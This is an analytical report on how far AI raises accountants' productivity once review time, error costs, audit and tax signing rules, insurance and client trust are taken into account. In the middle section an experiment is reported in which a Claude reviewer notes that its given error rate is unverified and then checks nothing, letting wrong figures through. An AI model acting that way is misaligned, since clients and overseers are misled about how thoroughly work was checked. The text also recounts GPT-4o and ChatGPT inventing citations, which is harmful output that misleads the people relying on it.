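Win rates have risen a lot since GPT-5. When Patwardhan and colleagues presented the benchmark at a 2026 machine-learning conference, the top model matched or beat the experts on about 74% of comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gave 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These newer figures count ties as well as wins, which seems reasonable because a draft as good as the expert's doesn't need redoing.

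The table below puts such rates into the formula, ignoring the few minutes the model needs. The last column also adds review to the human's own work.

| Drafts good enough to use | One try, then by hand | Repeated tries | One try, if human work is reviewed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.30 | 1.85 | 1.40 |
| 74% | 1.89 | 2.74 | 2.12 |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 2.38 | 3.15 | 2.75 |
| 95% | 3.13 | 3.52 | 3.81 |
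| 100% | 3.71 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

The bottom row shows the case where the model never fails and the expert still reviews everything. Each task then takes 109 minutes instead of 404, so no improvement in the model can raise the multiplier above 3.7.

A multiplier of ten would leave about 40 minutes per task. Even if every draft were perfect, the expert would have to cut review to 37% of its present time by reading faster or leaving most of the work unread. At the rate GPT-5.5's drafts fail, a multiplier of ten is impossible even if review takes no time, because redoing the failed drafts takes 61 minutes per task, averaged over all tasks.

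Models released since April have no published win rate against professionals that would update the table. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) instead gives Elo scores, which rank models by comparing them with one another. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 254 points above GPT-5.5, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer its work about 81% of the time. Its win rate against professionals is therefore probably above 85%, but the Elo scores can't show by how much. The scores come from an adaptation of GDPval by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), which also found that the later GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol.

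Automated graders can't yet replace human review. OpenAI's grader agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 71%.

### Objections to the formula

The formula includes review time for the AI's work but not for the human's. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that professionals usually check their own work or have a supervisor check it. If both need 109 minutes of review, the comparison is 513 minutes against 109, and the ceiling rises to 4.7. This version is fairer for accounting, since firms already review what juniors prepare. The same calculation gave a ceiling of 4 for the restaurant's books, which took 6 hours to prepare and 2 to check.

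Reviewers also get faster with practice, and 109 minutes may be too high an estimate even for their first reviews. The graders were seeing each task for the first time, and had to rank at least two deliverables and justify the ranking. A manager who knows the client would start with more context. If review took half as long, GPT-5.5's multiplier would rise from 2.4 to 3.5 and the ceiling to 7.4. But a reviewer who is about to sign may need to trace figures back to invoices, which a grader doesn't have to do to decide which deliverable is better.

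A failed draft rarely has to be thrown away. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recalculated GPT-5's multiplier assuming that fixing a failure could take anything from no work to a full redo, and got a range of 1.12 to 3.56. Ratings of how bad the failures were narrow this range a little. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the drafts GPT-5 had lost on, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% were bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only that 29%, GPT-5's multiplier would be about 2.2, but the expert would be accepting weaker work.

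Other omissions make the formula overstate the gain. About 3% of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and the formula treats such a failure as no worse than a redo. It also assumes that the reviewer always notices the failure. The column for repeated tries assumes that attempts are independent, but models tend to fail the same tasks again. In APEX-Accounting, eight independent tries at Claude Fable 5's single-try success rate would have solved about 55% of the tasks at least once, but the model solved 20%.

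GDPval's requests are also unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Someone in an accounting firm has to write those details down or answer questions about them, and the formula doesn't include that time.

Recorded times are lower than the formula's. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared how long experts took to do the 220 public tasks with and without AI, counting setup, prompting, waiting, review and correction in the time with AI. Experts with AI took about 23% less time, a multiplier of 1.3. Their work may also have been better, because a model working alone matched or beat it only about half as often as it matched or beat the unaided experts' work. However, an AI judge made those comparisons, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32.

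### Hours spent checking

The most quoted figures on checking in finance departments come from a survey that the accounting software company Sage commissioned from the research firm IDC. In February 2026, IDC surveyed 2,275 senior finance decision-makers at companies with 20 to 1,999 employees. Of these, 48% reported at least 15 hours a week of checking, and 19% reported at least 30, according to Sage's press release, *Finance Leaders say AI ROI is being eroded by trust gaps* (2026).

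The average, about 12.9 hours, would be a third of one person's week but only 4% of the working time of a team of eight. Permenter and Bindels (2026) warn in *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function*, the IDC brief on the survey, that respondents may have given either their own hours or their team's. The question also covered "AI or automated systems", so some of the hours may go to checking ordinary software that the company has used for years.

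Survey respondents also estimated how much of the time AI saved them went on reconstructing how it had reached its results, and the average was about 26%. (The press release describes this as 26% of finance leaders, which is a different claim.) If AI frees 30% of the week, this work reduces the time freed to about 22% of the week and the multiplier from 1.43 to 1.29. Sage sells software that it promotes as easier to check, so it benefits if checking looks time-consuming.

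Fixing mistakes also takes time. TechRound reports on a survey by Dext, another accounting software vendor, in which 44% of accountants spent up to 3 hours a month correcting AI's mistakes and 39% spent 4 to 10 hours. Ten hours is about 6% of a 160-hour month. In software development, the evaluation group METR timed 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. Lijo's reanalysis found that they spent 14.9 minutes per task on fixes after a colleague's review when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

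Many accountants don't check every AI output. According to an Earmark Podcast discussion of a 2026 report by the software review site Capterra, nearly half were checking every output and a third were catching errors.

In *Is AI Cutting Accounting Jobs?*, podcast host Blake Oliver argues that AI has moved the bottleneck from preparers to reviewers, because a reviewer can skim a junior's workpaper but not an AI's, whose wrong answers look just like its right ones. In the restaurant example, a firm with three preparers and one reviewer can serve 80 restaurants. If AI takes over the preparation, the reviewer still has no spare time, so the firm gets its multiplier of 4 by serving the same 80 restaurants without the preparers. It can't take on more restaurants unless it trains some of the preparers to review.

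### Trusting AI too much or too little

Lijo models how long a reviewer should check a draft, assuming each extra minute is less likely than the last to turn up an error. In one example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to fix, while a missed error takes up 10 hours of someone's time. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI makes an error in more than about 0.85% of its drafts. Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, from under a minute at 1% to about 12 minutes at 10%.

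A reviewer who follows this rule misses errors in about 0.85% of drafts, however good the AI is, until it is good enough not to check. Up to that point, better AI makes the work faster but not more accurate, whereas easier checking improves both. If an error took 2.5 minutes to find instead of 5, the reviewer of an AI that makes errors in 10% of its drafts would need about 8 minutes per draft instead of 12 and would miss half as many errors. This supports the requests finance leaders made in IDC's interviews for source references and lists of exceptions.

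Reviewers who trust the AI too much look efficient but lose time overall. If the AI errs in 10% of drafts and the reviewer believes it errs in 1%, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes a draft, but dealing with the extra errors turns that into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Checking as if the AI were ten times worse than it is wastes only about 7 minutes.

Lijo also weighs the time saved in the Boston Consulting Group trial against the errors. On the business recommendation that GPT-4 handled badly, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The time saved was worth it only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. A wrong figure in a loan application would take far longer.

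Accountants can also trust AI too little. *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) describes two experiments that researchers from the University of Illinois and Erasmus University Rotterdam ran with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Before working on an audit case, some auditors wrote about their weakest professional skill and others about their strongest. Those who wrote about a weakness were more likely to heavily discount good advice that relied on AI. The researchers think firms make auditors defensive in the same way when they tell them to "upskill". An auditor who ignores sound advice and redoes the work saves no time, but doesn't harm the client.

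Better AI may make careful review harder. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, argues that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, so checking very accurate work can cost more. It cites research by Bastani and Cachon, who find that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as AI improves. This conflicts with Lijo's model, in which the chance of catching a given error doesn't depend on how rare errors are. If inspectors do lose concentration, the 109 minutes of review might not shrink as fast as the models improve.

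### Ways to review less

A firm could check only a sample of the AI's work. Suppose the AI gets 5% of the 80 restaurants' books wrong each month, and the reviewer reads 16 sets instead of all 80. That saves 128 hours of review and lets through about 3.2 faulty sets. Sampling therefore saves time overall if a faulty set takes less than 40 hours to deal with. It suits a restaurant's internal monthly report better than its tax return.

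The firm also needs to know the error rate, which small samples measure poorly. Under a standard statistical rule that Lijo uses, a firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below a given limit after enough consecutive checks without an error. The number of checks needed is about three divided by the limit. A 5% limit takes about 60 sets of books, less than a month's work for the reviewer, and a 1% limit takes about 300, or nearly four months' work. The results apply only to the same kind of work, and a firm should probably start again when its vendor changes the model.

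A firm that uses the saved time to grow has more books in which to make mistakes. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, a review agency receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate, but still approves 50% more harmful ones.

A firm could also have people check only the entries that the software flags as uncertain. That works only if they act on the flags, and Choi and Xie found that less experienced accountants don't always do so. Flags also miss errors in entries that the software rates with high confidence. In the earlier example, ten of the 50 flagged transactions were wrong. If five of the other 950 were also wrong, an accountant who read only the flagged ones would miss a third of the errors. The finance leaders IDC interviewed described plausible results based on the wrong data more often than dramatic failures, and software may not flag such results.

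An AI can also check its own work before a person sees it. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a longer prompt that told it to inspect its files as images and compare them with the instructions. GPT-5 then looked at its deliverables in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and its win rate rose by about 5 percentage points. By the formula, that would raise GPT-5's one-try multiplier from 1.12 to about 1.19.

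Lijo tested a second AI as the reviewer. One Claude model received short financial briefs containing nine figures about three companies, some with a planted wrong figure, and could look up the companies' filings one line at a time. The instructions told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, enough to check every figure.

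The reviewer trusted the error rate in its instructions. When 30% of the briefs contained an error and the instructions gave the true rate, it let no errors through. When the instructions instead put the rate at 3%, it made no lookups on 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the time values it had been given, it saved 21 minutes a brief on checking and lost 135 minutes to missed errors. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In many reviews, it noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

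The experiment tested one reviewer model on planted errors, so it provides no direct evidence about human reviewers. It also tested an easy kind of review, because looking up the right line was enough to resolve each error. If an AI books a new oven as a repair, there is no wrong figure to look up. A second AI might catch the error by asking what the invoice was for, or it might make the same mistake, as happened when Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both made the same error with the new tenant's square footage.

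## Who signs the work and who pays for errors

Even if a second AI caught every mistake, somebody would still have to sign the audit report or tax return. The signer answers for errors, including those that software made. The main audit and tax rules require a person at the end of the process but don't limit how many jobs that person can sign. Some accountants see the signer's responsibility as a lasting limit on how much work one person can take on.

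### What an audit partner has to do

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its supervision standard, *AS 1201*, makes one engagement partner responsible for each audit. Other team members can help supervise, but the partner "retains primary responsibility."

Before the firm releases its report, the partner must read enough of the file to determine that the team did the audit as planned, that its significant judgments were appropriate, and that the evidence supports the conclusions. The partner or a supervising colleague must also review the rest of the team's work. How closely they check it depends on the size and complexity of the company, the risk of a material misstatement, and the skill of whoever did the work. The auditing standard doesn't mention AI, but by the same logic a partner would check an unreliable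 AI agent's work at least as closely as a new junior's.

The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires the audit file to show who did the work, who reviewed it and when, clearly enough for an experienced auditor from outside the team to follow. The team must also keep any evidence that contradicts its conclusions. A spoken explanation alone can't fill a gap found later. The partner and other supervisors must finish their reviews before the firm releases the report, and the firm then has 14 days to archive the file. An AI agent could write most of these records, but a person must still do the review they describe.

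Many other countries use the international standard ISA 220 or base their own rules on it. It requires the partner to be involved enough throughout the audit to determine whether the team's significant judgments and conclusions are appropriate. The partner must review the financial statements and the draft report before dating the report. The accompanying guidance warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

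ISA 220 requires the partner to be involved in each audit, but neither it nor the PCAOB's standards set a maximum number of audits per partner. The PCAOB also requires a second reviewer from outside the team. Suppose an audit takes 1,000 hours, with 50 for the partner, 100 for the managers and second reviewer together, and 850 for the juniors. If AI did all of the juniors' work and the reviews took no longer, 150 hours would remain, a productivity multiplier of about 6.7.

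Some leaders of large firms expect much less than that soon. They estimate that AI could do 20% to 30% of a typical audit by 2029, according to *AI is changing professional judgment. Now what?*, a 2026 newsletter from CPA.com, which sells services to accounting firms. That is a multiplier of at most 1.25 to 1.43. Over the next few years, the share of the work that AI can do will probably limit output more than the partner's duties will.

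### What a tax preparer has to do

In the United States, the paid preparer with primary responsibility for a tax return's overall accuracy has to sign it. Section 6694 of the Internal Revenue Code penalizes preparers who take a position without adequate legal support if the client underpays tax as a result. The penalty is the larger of $1,000 or half the preparer's fee, rising to the larger of $5,000 or 75% of the fee for willful or reckless conduct. If the fee is $400, the $1,000 penalty is 2.5 times what the preparer earned.

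A preparer who had reasonable cause and acted in good faith can avoid the smaller penalty. Preparers may generally rely on facts from the client without verifying them, but they have to ask questions if the facts look wrong or incomplete. Suppose a client claims a child as a dependent but mentions in an email that the child lives with the other parent. A preparer who lets software fill in the return and never reads the email could face a penalty.

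Section 6695(g) adds due-diligence duties for the earned income credit, the child tax credit, the main education credit, and head-of-household status. For each one, the preparer must complete a checklist, work out the amount or eligibility, ask about inconsistencies and record the answers, and keep the records for three years. The penalty is more than $600 per failure, so a preparer who failed on all four in one return could owe more than $2,400. The preparer can use software for the questions and the checklist but still owes the penalty for any failure.

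These rules don't limit how many returns one person can sign either. A preparer who spends two hours on each return can finish 250 in a 500-hour season. If AI prepared the returns and the preparer spent 15 minutes checking each one, the preparer could sign 2,000, a multiplier of 8. But 15 minutes may not be enough to notice the email about the child.

Monthly bookkeeping, which most of the AI products target, has no comparable rule. In the United States anyone can keep a restaurant's books, and nobody has to sign statements that only the owner reads. A CPA's signature becomes necessary when, for example, a bank asks for audited statements. A client can still sue a bookkeeper for a costly mistake, and if the bookkeeper is a CPA firm, its records become part of its defense. HeplerBroom (2026), a law firm, says the profession's quality-management rules are meant to create "a defensible record"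 of how a firm actually works.

### What regulators have said about AI

In March 2026 the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on generative and agentic AI in audits, which it calls the first from any audit regulator. The human auditor "is always accountable", according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), and the guidance doesn't change that.

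*Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (FRC, 2026) lets firms decide how much to check. The right amount of review depends on how the tool performed in testing, how well the firm has trained its staff, and how the auditor will use the output. In one hypothetical example, a firm builds a tool that summarizes a company's board minutes and points auditors to the important parts. The auditors still have to read the minutes themselves, so the tool may save them little time. The firm considered a more complex system that might have let them skip the reading, but doubted that current models would be reliable enough.

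The FRC also accepts that a tool with more errors can be the better choice if it lowers the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion. A tool that checks all 5,000 of a company's contracts and gets a few wrong might find more problems than an auditor who checks 50 perfectly.

To use that freedom well, a firm has to know how its tools affect its audits. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) reported that the six largest UK firms did not formally monitor this. They mostly counted how many teams used the more common tools, typically to manage software licenses. The firms gave their answers in 2024, when their generative AI was mainly chatbots and other productivity aids, so they may monitor more now.

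The PCAOB has not written a standard specifically for AI. Its recent amendments on analyzing electronic data apply fully to calendar-year 2026 audits but don't specifically address AI, according to *AI standard setting regulation in audit, part 1*, an article from California's CPA society. Audit firms assume that existing standards allow AI, but they have no safe harbor, a procedure that would protect them from penalties if they followed it.

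PCAOB inspectors have already faulted firms for using AI to look for unusual journal entries without documenting how they calibrated the software, what data it used, or how they dealt with false alarms. CalCPA points out that this counts as a deficiency even if the software's results were right. One PCAOB board member has warned that inspectors could ask for so much documentation that AI becomes more expensive to defend than sampling by hand. Time spent on such records reduces the multiplier, just as time spent on review does.

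PCAOB officials have emphasized different points about AI. In November 2025, board member Christina Ho said the board had fallen behind on technology and that firms needed clear guidance (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). A month later, acting chair George Botic warned that relying too much on AI could threaten auditors' skepticism and judgment (CFO Brew, *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB*, 2025). The current chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI will strengthen accounting but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, *PCAOB's Logothetis*, September 2026).

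AI can also add work to an audit. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main professional body, issued a practice aid on AI for auditors. It advises them to find out early how much a client relies on AI in its financial reporting (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). As more clients let AI agents keep their ledgers, auditors will have to test those agents too.

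### Errors that cost firms money

The best-known refund for AI errors was in consulting. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a report for the federal employment department on the system that penalizes welfare recipients, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited research papers that don't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected it, disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final installment of its fee.

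Deloitte therefore kept most of the money, and the department said the report's recommendations had not changed. The embarrassment probably hurt Deloitte more than the refund did. Late that year, journalists found false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte's Canadian firm had written for Newfoundland and Labrador for about C$1.6 million. Deloitte stood by the plan's recommendations and said it would correct the citations.

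Courts have penalized lawyers for AI errors in filings they signed. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The judge did not object to their using AI, but held that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

These cases came to light because anyone can look up a citation. A comparable accounting error, such as software booking a new oven as a repair, may surface in a tax examination three years later or never be found. Public cases therefore show who pays once someone finds an error, but they give little idea of how often AI makes one.

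### What insurers and AI makers will pay for

Accounting firms carry professional liability insurance, which covers claims over negligent work. Its price and terms may come to depend on how a firm uses AI. CalCPA's *The CPA's AI checklist* associates AI that helps professionals under their supervision with lower liability than AI that advises clients or makes decisions with no human oversight. An insurer that took the same view would charge more for the second kind of use, which could allow the largest productivity multipliers.

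In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an exclusion that removes cover for almost any claim connected with AI from several kinds of liability policy, including professional liability. A firm with that clause in its policy would have to pay for its AI software's mistakes itself, and might also lose cover for a mistake by its staff on a job where they had used AI.

Other insurers have started to sell cover for AI errors. Also in 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy from the startup Armilla that pays out if an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. If a tool gets 95% of answers right at first and later falls to 85%, the policy could cover the resulting losses, but the firm would still pay for errors within the original 5%.

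AI makers accept little of the risk of errors. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms in 2025 gave no warranty that the output was accurate and generally capped the companies' liability at about what the customer had paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a small firm that pays $3,000 a year for a model could recover at most about that much, even if an error cost it $50,000. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

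Tax software shows how a warranty on AI accounting work might develop. Intuit promises to pay the penalties and interest if TurboTax makes a calculation error. It can afford to because the arithmetic is almost always right and a mistake is easy to prove. The promise doesn't cover wrong facts entered by the customer. An AI maker could probably offer a similar warranty on bank reconciliations well before it could offer one on decisions about whether a $900 cash withdrawal was a business expense.

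### Minutes saved against the cost of errors

A firm can compare the value of the time AI saves with the expected loss from errors, which is the probability of an error multiplied by its cost. Suppose AI cuts the time to prepare and check a tax return from 150 minutes to 60. If an hour of the accountant's time costs the firm $60, the 90 minutes saved are worth $90.

Now suppose that one return in 100 goes out with an error that the accountant would not have made without AI, and that each of these errors costs the firm $3,000 in penalties, corrections and compensation. The expected loss is 0.01 × $3,000, or $30 per return, so the firm still gains $60 on each return. But $30 is also the cost of 30 minutes' work, so the loss is equivalent to spending 90 minutes on a return instead of 60, which lowers the multiplier from 2.5 to 1.67.

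The firm breaks even when the extra error rate is $90/$3,000, or 3%. The table shows the break-even rate for the same $90 saving when an error costs more or less. The costs are invented.

| Error | Cost to the firm | Highest extra error rate worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| A lunch in the wrong account | $15 | Any |
| A mistake on a simple tax return | $3,000 | 3% |
| Wrong revenue in a loan application | $50,000 | 0.18%, or 1 job in 560 |
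| An audit opinion that misleads a lender | $1,000,000 | 0.009%, or 1 job in 11,000 |

For the last row, the firm could hardly check whether its error rate was below the limit. A rule of thumb for sampling is to divide three by the limit, which means the firm would need about 33,000 jobs in a row without such an error. A partner who signs audits has to review each one instead, which reduces the saving.

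Insurance protects the firm from a single ruinous claim, but it doesn't remove the expected loss. With a $10,000 deductible, the firm in the last row pays only the first $10,000 of the $1 million, so the break-even rate for the firm rises to 0.9%. But if one job in 10,000 leads to such a claim, the insurer needs about $99 per job to cover its share, which is more than the $90 that AI saved. A firm that counts only its deductible will use AI too freely until the insurer raises the premium.

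Only the extra errors count in this calculation, because accountants make mistakes without AI too. If AI made fewer costly errors than the people it replaced, the expected loss would fall, and liability would become a reason to use more AI. Liability law, which makes firms cautious about unreliable agents, could eventually penalize them for not using a reliable one.

### Whether liability is a lasting limit

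CPA.com's newsletter argues that accountants will still have liability to offer when AI's judgment is as good as theirs. It cites a Stanford study in which 16 law professors graded nearly 3,000 answers to students' questions without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer to another professor's 75% of the time, and marked 3.5% of the AI's answers as harmful to students, compared with 12% of the professors'. The newsletter concludes that firms can no longer sell better reasoning, but can sell what AI "structurally cannot hold", such as the signature and the legal duty to the client. CPA.com has an interest in this view because its customers are the people who sign the work.

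But these rules can change. *Leading with clarity* (2025), a PCAOB speech to one of its advisory groups, argues that the board "cannot afford to be the outlier" that discourages useful technology. By May 2026, commenters had asked the PCAOB in dozens of letters to put AI and private-equity ownership of accounting firms at the top of its agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). Insurers are already writing policies for AI errors, and an AI maker confident in its product could offer a warranty to win customers.

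The two sides are partly talking about different things. Insurance and warranties change who pays for errors, and both are likely to spread as insurers collect data on AI's errors. The duty to sign looks much harder to shift to software, since neither the FRC nor the PCAOB has proposed allowing that. But requiring a human signer still allows large multipliers, such as 6.7 in the audit example and 8 in the tax one. The multiplier is limited mostly by how much the signer has to read before signing, and the FRC has already said that review can be lighter when a tool proves reliable.

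Uncertainty about the rules may slow firms down more than the rules do. DAC Beachcroft, a British law firm, finds that much of the audit market outside the leading adopters is holding off on spending much on AI, partly because of the regulatory risk. Numica has avoided part of the problem by buying the practices that use its software. It can't blame an outside vendor for a wrong return, so it has a direct reason to make the software accurate. It can also decide how many clients each of its CPAs signs for.

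## What clients trust and what they will pay for

A tax preparer who can safely sign 2,000 returns in a season still needs 2,000 clients who accept sharing a preparer with that many others. Some clients may want an accountant who knows them, which limits how many clients one accountant can serve, and therefore the multiplier. Others may not mind but refuse to pay the old fee for work that now takes 15 minutes. Lower fees don't reduce the multiplier, but they pass the gain from the firm to its clients.

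### Admitting to the use of AI

Disclosing AI use lowered trust in all 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 participants, according to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

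Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output, which is roughly what an accounting firm would want to tell its clients. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann) attributes the drop to lower perceived legitimacy, meaning that people see AI as a less proper way to do the job. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear.

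Disclosing AI use may reduce clients' trust, but keeping quiet is riskier, because trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use. Transparency about when and how accountants use AI was also one of clients' main requests in Karbon's *The Future of Client Trust in the Age of AI*, a 2026 survey of 350 American business owners and leaders who deal with an outside accounting firm. Ober reports that the trust penalty may fade as AI becomes more common and better understood.

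### Audits, valuations and tax advice

Professional investors seem to welcome AI in audits. In the Center for Audit Quality's *Institutional Investor Survey Q2 2025* (2025), 90% of 102 investors at American institutions said AI would increase their trust in audit results, and only 1% said AI would reduce it. The Center represents the auditors of listed companies. Its survey introduced AI as a support for the audit, so the investors probably weren't picturing an audit without people. Overreliance on AI or a lack of human oversight was the biggest concern for 24% of them.

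Emily Griffith and two colleagues asked 115 financial executives to value a fictional company's patent after seeing an estimate from its auditor. Some executives read that a human had made the estimate, and others that the audit firm's AI system had. The researchers also varied whether the company used AI in its own reporting. When the company didn't, executives found the AI's estimate nearly as reasonable as the human's. When it did, they moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure if it came from AI, a difference of about $1 million, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026).

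Investors reacted worse to stock market forecasts made with AI and distrusted advice from ChatGPT, perhaps even more than advice from an unnamed AI model, according to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024). One possible reason they react differently to AI in audits is that an audit firm is responsible for its AI's estimate, while nobody is responsible for a forecast that turns out wrong.

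Whether taxpayers would rather pay for a human or an AI to check their return may depend on what the check is for. Black, Inger and Messer (2025), in *Individual Tax Preparation Fees and the Effects of Artificial Intelligence Offerings*, asked 318 American taxpayers to imagine finishing a return in basic software that then offered a further check for a fee. When the check was for errors that might trigger an audit, participants rated their likelihood of paying at 4.55 out of 7 for human professionals and 3.82 for an AI assistant. When it was for extra tax savings, the ratings were 4.05 and 4.04. The difference between the two kinds of check was only marginally significant, and nobody paid real money. Participants who said they trusted AI in daily life preferred to pay for the AI.

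Swider's *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors* describes a similar experiment with 302 participants. They read about a self-employed web developer who asked either a CPA or a chatbot whether some lunches were tax-deductible. The CPA and the chatbot gave identically worded advice. Participants expected the developer to rely less on the chatbot, mainly because they thought the CPA knew more about tax and cared more about lowering the bill. Still, compared with people who saw no advice, they were more likely to expect a deduction if the chatbot recommended it, and less likely if it didn't.

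### What people say and what they buy

The penalty can be larger in real purchases than in the ratings. Since August 2023 Kickstarter, a website where people fund projects in advance, has required creators to disclose how they use AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) compared projects that used AI with those that didn't, before and after the change. The rule cut AI projects' funding by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%. The losses were larger for projects that used more AI and smaller when creators disclosed specific details.

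Kickstarter backers send money to strangers without audited accounts or past dealings to judge them by. A restaurant owner who has used the same accountant for ten years has much better evidence of the quality of the work, so a disclosure would probably matter less to them. It could matter more to an owner choosing a new accountant.

Small businesses also use AI for financial advice while saying that it can't replace their accountant. TechRadar's *SMBs are acting on financial advice from AI chatbots* reports that 70% of 500 small and mid-sized British companies often or always act on AI's financial, tax or business advice before they consult their accountant. Ravical, the vendor that commissioned the survey, benefits if accountants worry about this. In Karbon's survey, owners said that AI will not and cannot replace their accountant. Both results can be true because an owner can keep the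 accountant for the tax return and take everyday questions to a chatbot. Owners' stated distrust of AI may therefore be a better guide to whether they keep their accountant than to how much work they buy.

### How many clients one accountant can know

Bramwell's *Clients Believe AI Will Not and Cannot Replace Their Accountant* reports that most of the owners in Karbon's survey named the relationship, not accuracy or tax knowledge, as what AI could never replicate. Karbon sells software to accounting firms, which welcome this finding. If the owners mean it, each client needs some of the accountant's time, however fast the software is.

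The restaurant's monthly books took 6 hours to prepare and 2 to check. Suppose the accountant also spends a fixed time each month talking to each owner. The table shows how many clients fit into a 160-hour month, with the multiplier in brackets. The contact times are invented.

| Contact per client each month | Without AI | AI prepares the books | AI prepares them and checking takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
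| 15 minutes | 19 | 71 (3.7) | 213 (11) |
| 1 hour | 18 | 53 (3.0) | 107 (6.0) |
| 2 hours | 16 | 40 (2.5) | 64 (4.0) |
| 4 hours | 13 | 27 (2.0) | 36 (2.7) |

If each client needs an hour of contact, the accountant can serve at most 160 clients, even if preparation and checking take no time, so the multiplier can't exceed 9. If each client needs four hours, the limits are 40 clients and a multiplier of 3.

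Firms could shorten the accountant's contact with clients by having AI answer routine emails and a lower-paid colleague chase missing receipts. But contact may also grow. In Choi and Xie's study, accountants who used AI spent more of their time on work such as client communication. If contact rises from one hour to two when AI takes over preparation, the accountant serves 40 clients instead of 53, and the multiplier is 2.25 instead of 3.

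In large firms, partners do much of this work. *In age of AI, partners focus on relationships vs. productivity* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that as AI takes over routine tasks, firms are asking partners to focus on client relationships and not only on productivity. Suppose a partner works 1,800 hours a year, spends half of them reviewing work and running the team, and needs 30 hours a year for each client's meetings and calls. That partner has time for 30 clients. If AI took over all the reviewing and managing, the partner would have time for 60, so the partner's own multiplier would be at most 2, however many agents the firm runs.

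### Trust in a name

The contact limit applies only if clients want the accountant's time. *AI is changing professional judgment. Now what?* argues that clients need "a named human on the hook", and one person can be accountable for many clients. Big audit firms already depend on this kind of trust. An investor who relies on an audit opinion has usually never met the partner who signed it or the juniors who did the testing.

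Swider's experiment gives this view some support. Participants expected the developer to rely more on the CPA, even though the CPA sent only one email and participants read that the developer wouldn't be hiring the CPA. A long relationship or a signature on the return can't explain this expectation, so the professional title was probably enough.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment with customers of a large European savings bank, also supports this. Customers were more likely to follow investment advice when a human banker had the final say than when it came purely from AI. If a banker's approval is enough to win trust, the banker can give it in far less time than writing the advice would take.

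Schilke and Reimann's results count against this view, since telling people that a human had reviewed the AI's work didn't prevent the loss of trust. A firm's reputation depends on the quality of its work, so spreading reviewers too thinly puts that reputation at risk. Swider's participants also trusted the CPA partly because they thought the CPA was on the taxpayer's side, and a client who never speaks to the accountant may stop believing that.

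Clients' need for trust probably limits how many clients one accountant can serve more in some services than in others. A wage earner who wants a correct tax return may need only a named preparer, so trust hardly limits how many returns one preparer can handle. A restaurant owner deciding whether to open a second site wants to talk to somebody who knows the business.

### Who keeps the saving

When a firm bills by the hour, any time AI saves lowers the client's bill unless the firm raises its rate. A firm that charges a fixed fee keeps the saving until the client renegotiates or a competitor offers a lower price.

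Suppose an accountant charges $100 an hour and spends 8 hours a month on each of 20 restaurants, for $16,000 a month. AI then cuts the work to 4 hours per restaurant, so the accountant has time for 40. The table shows monthly revenue if the accountant stays at 20 clients or finds 20 more.

| Fee | Price per client | Revenue from 20 clients | Revenue from 40 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, at the old rate | $400 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
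| Fixed, unchanged | $800 | $16,000 | $32,000 |
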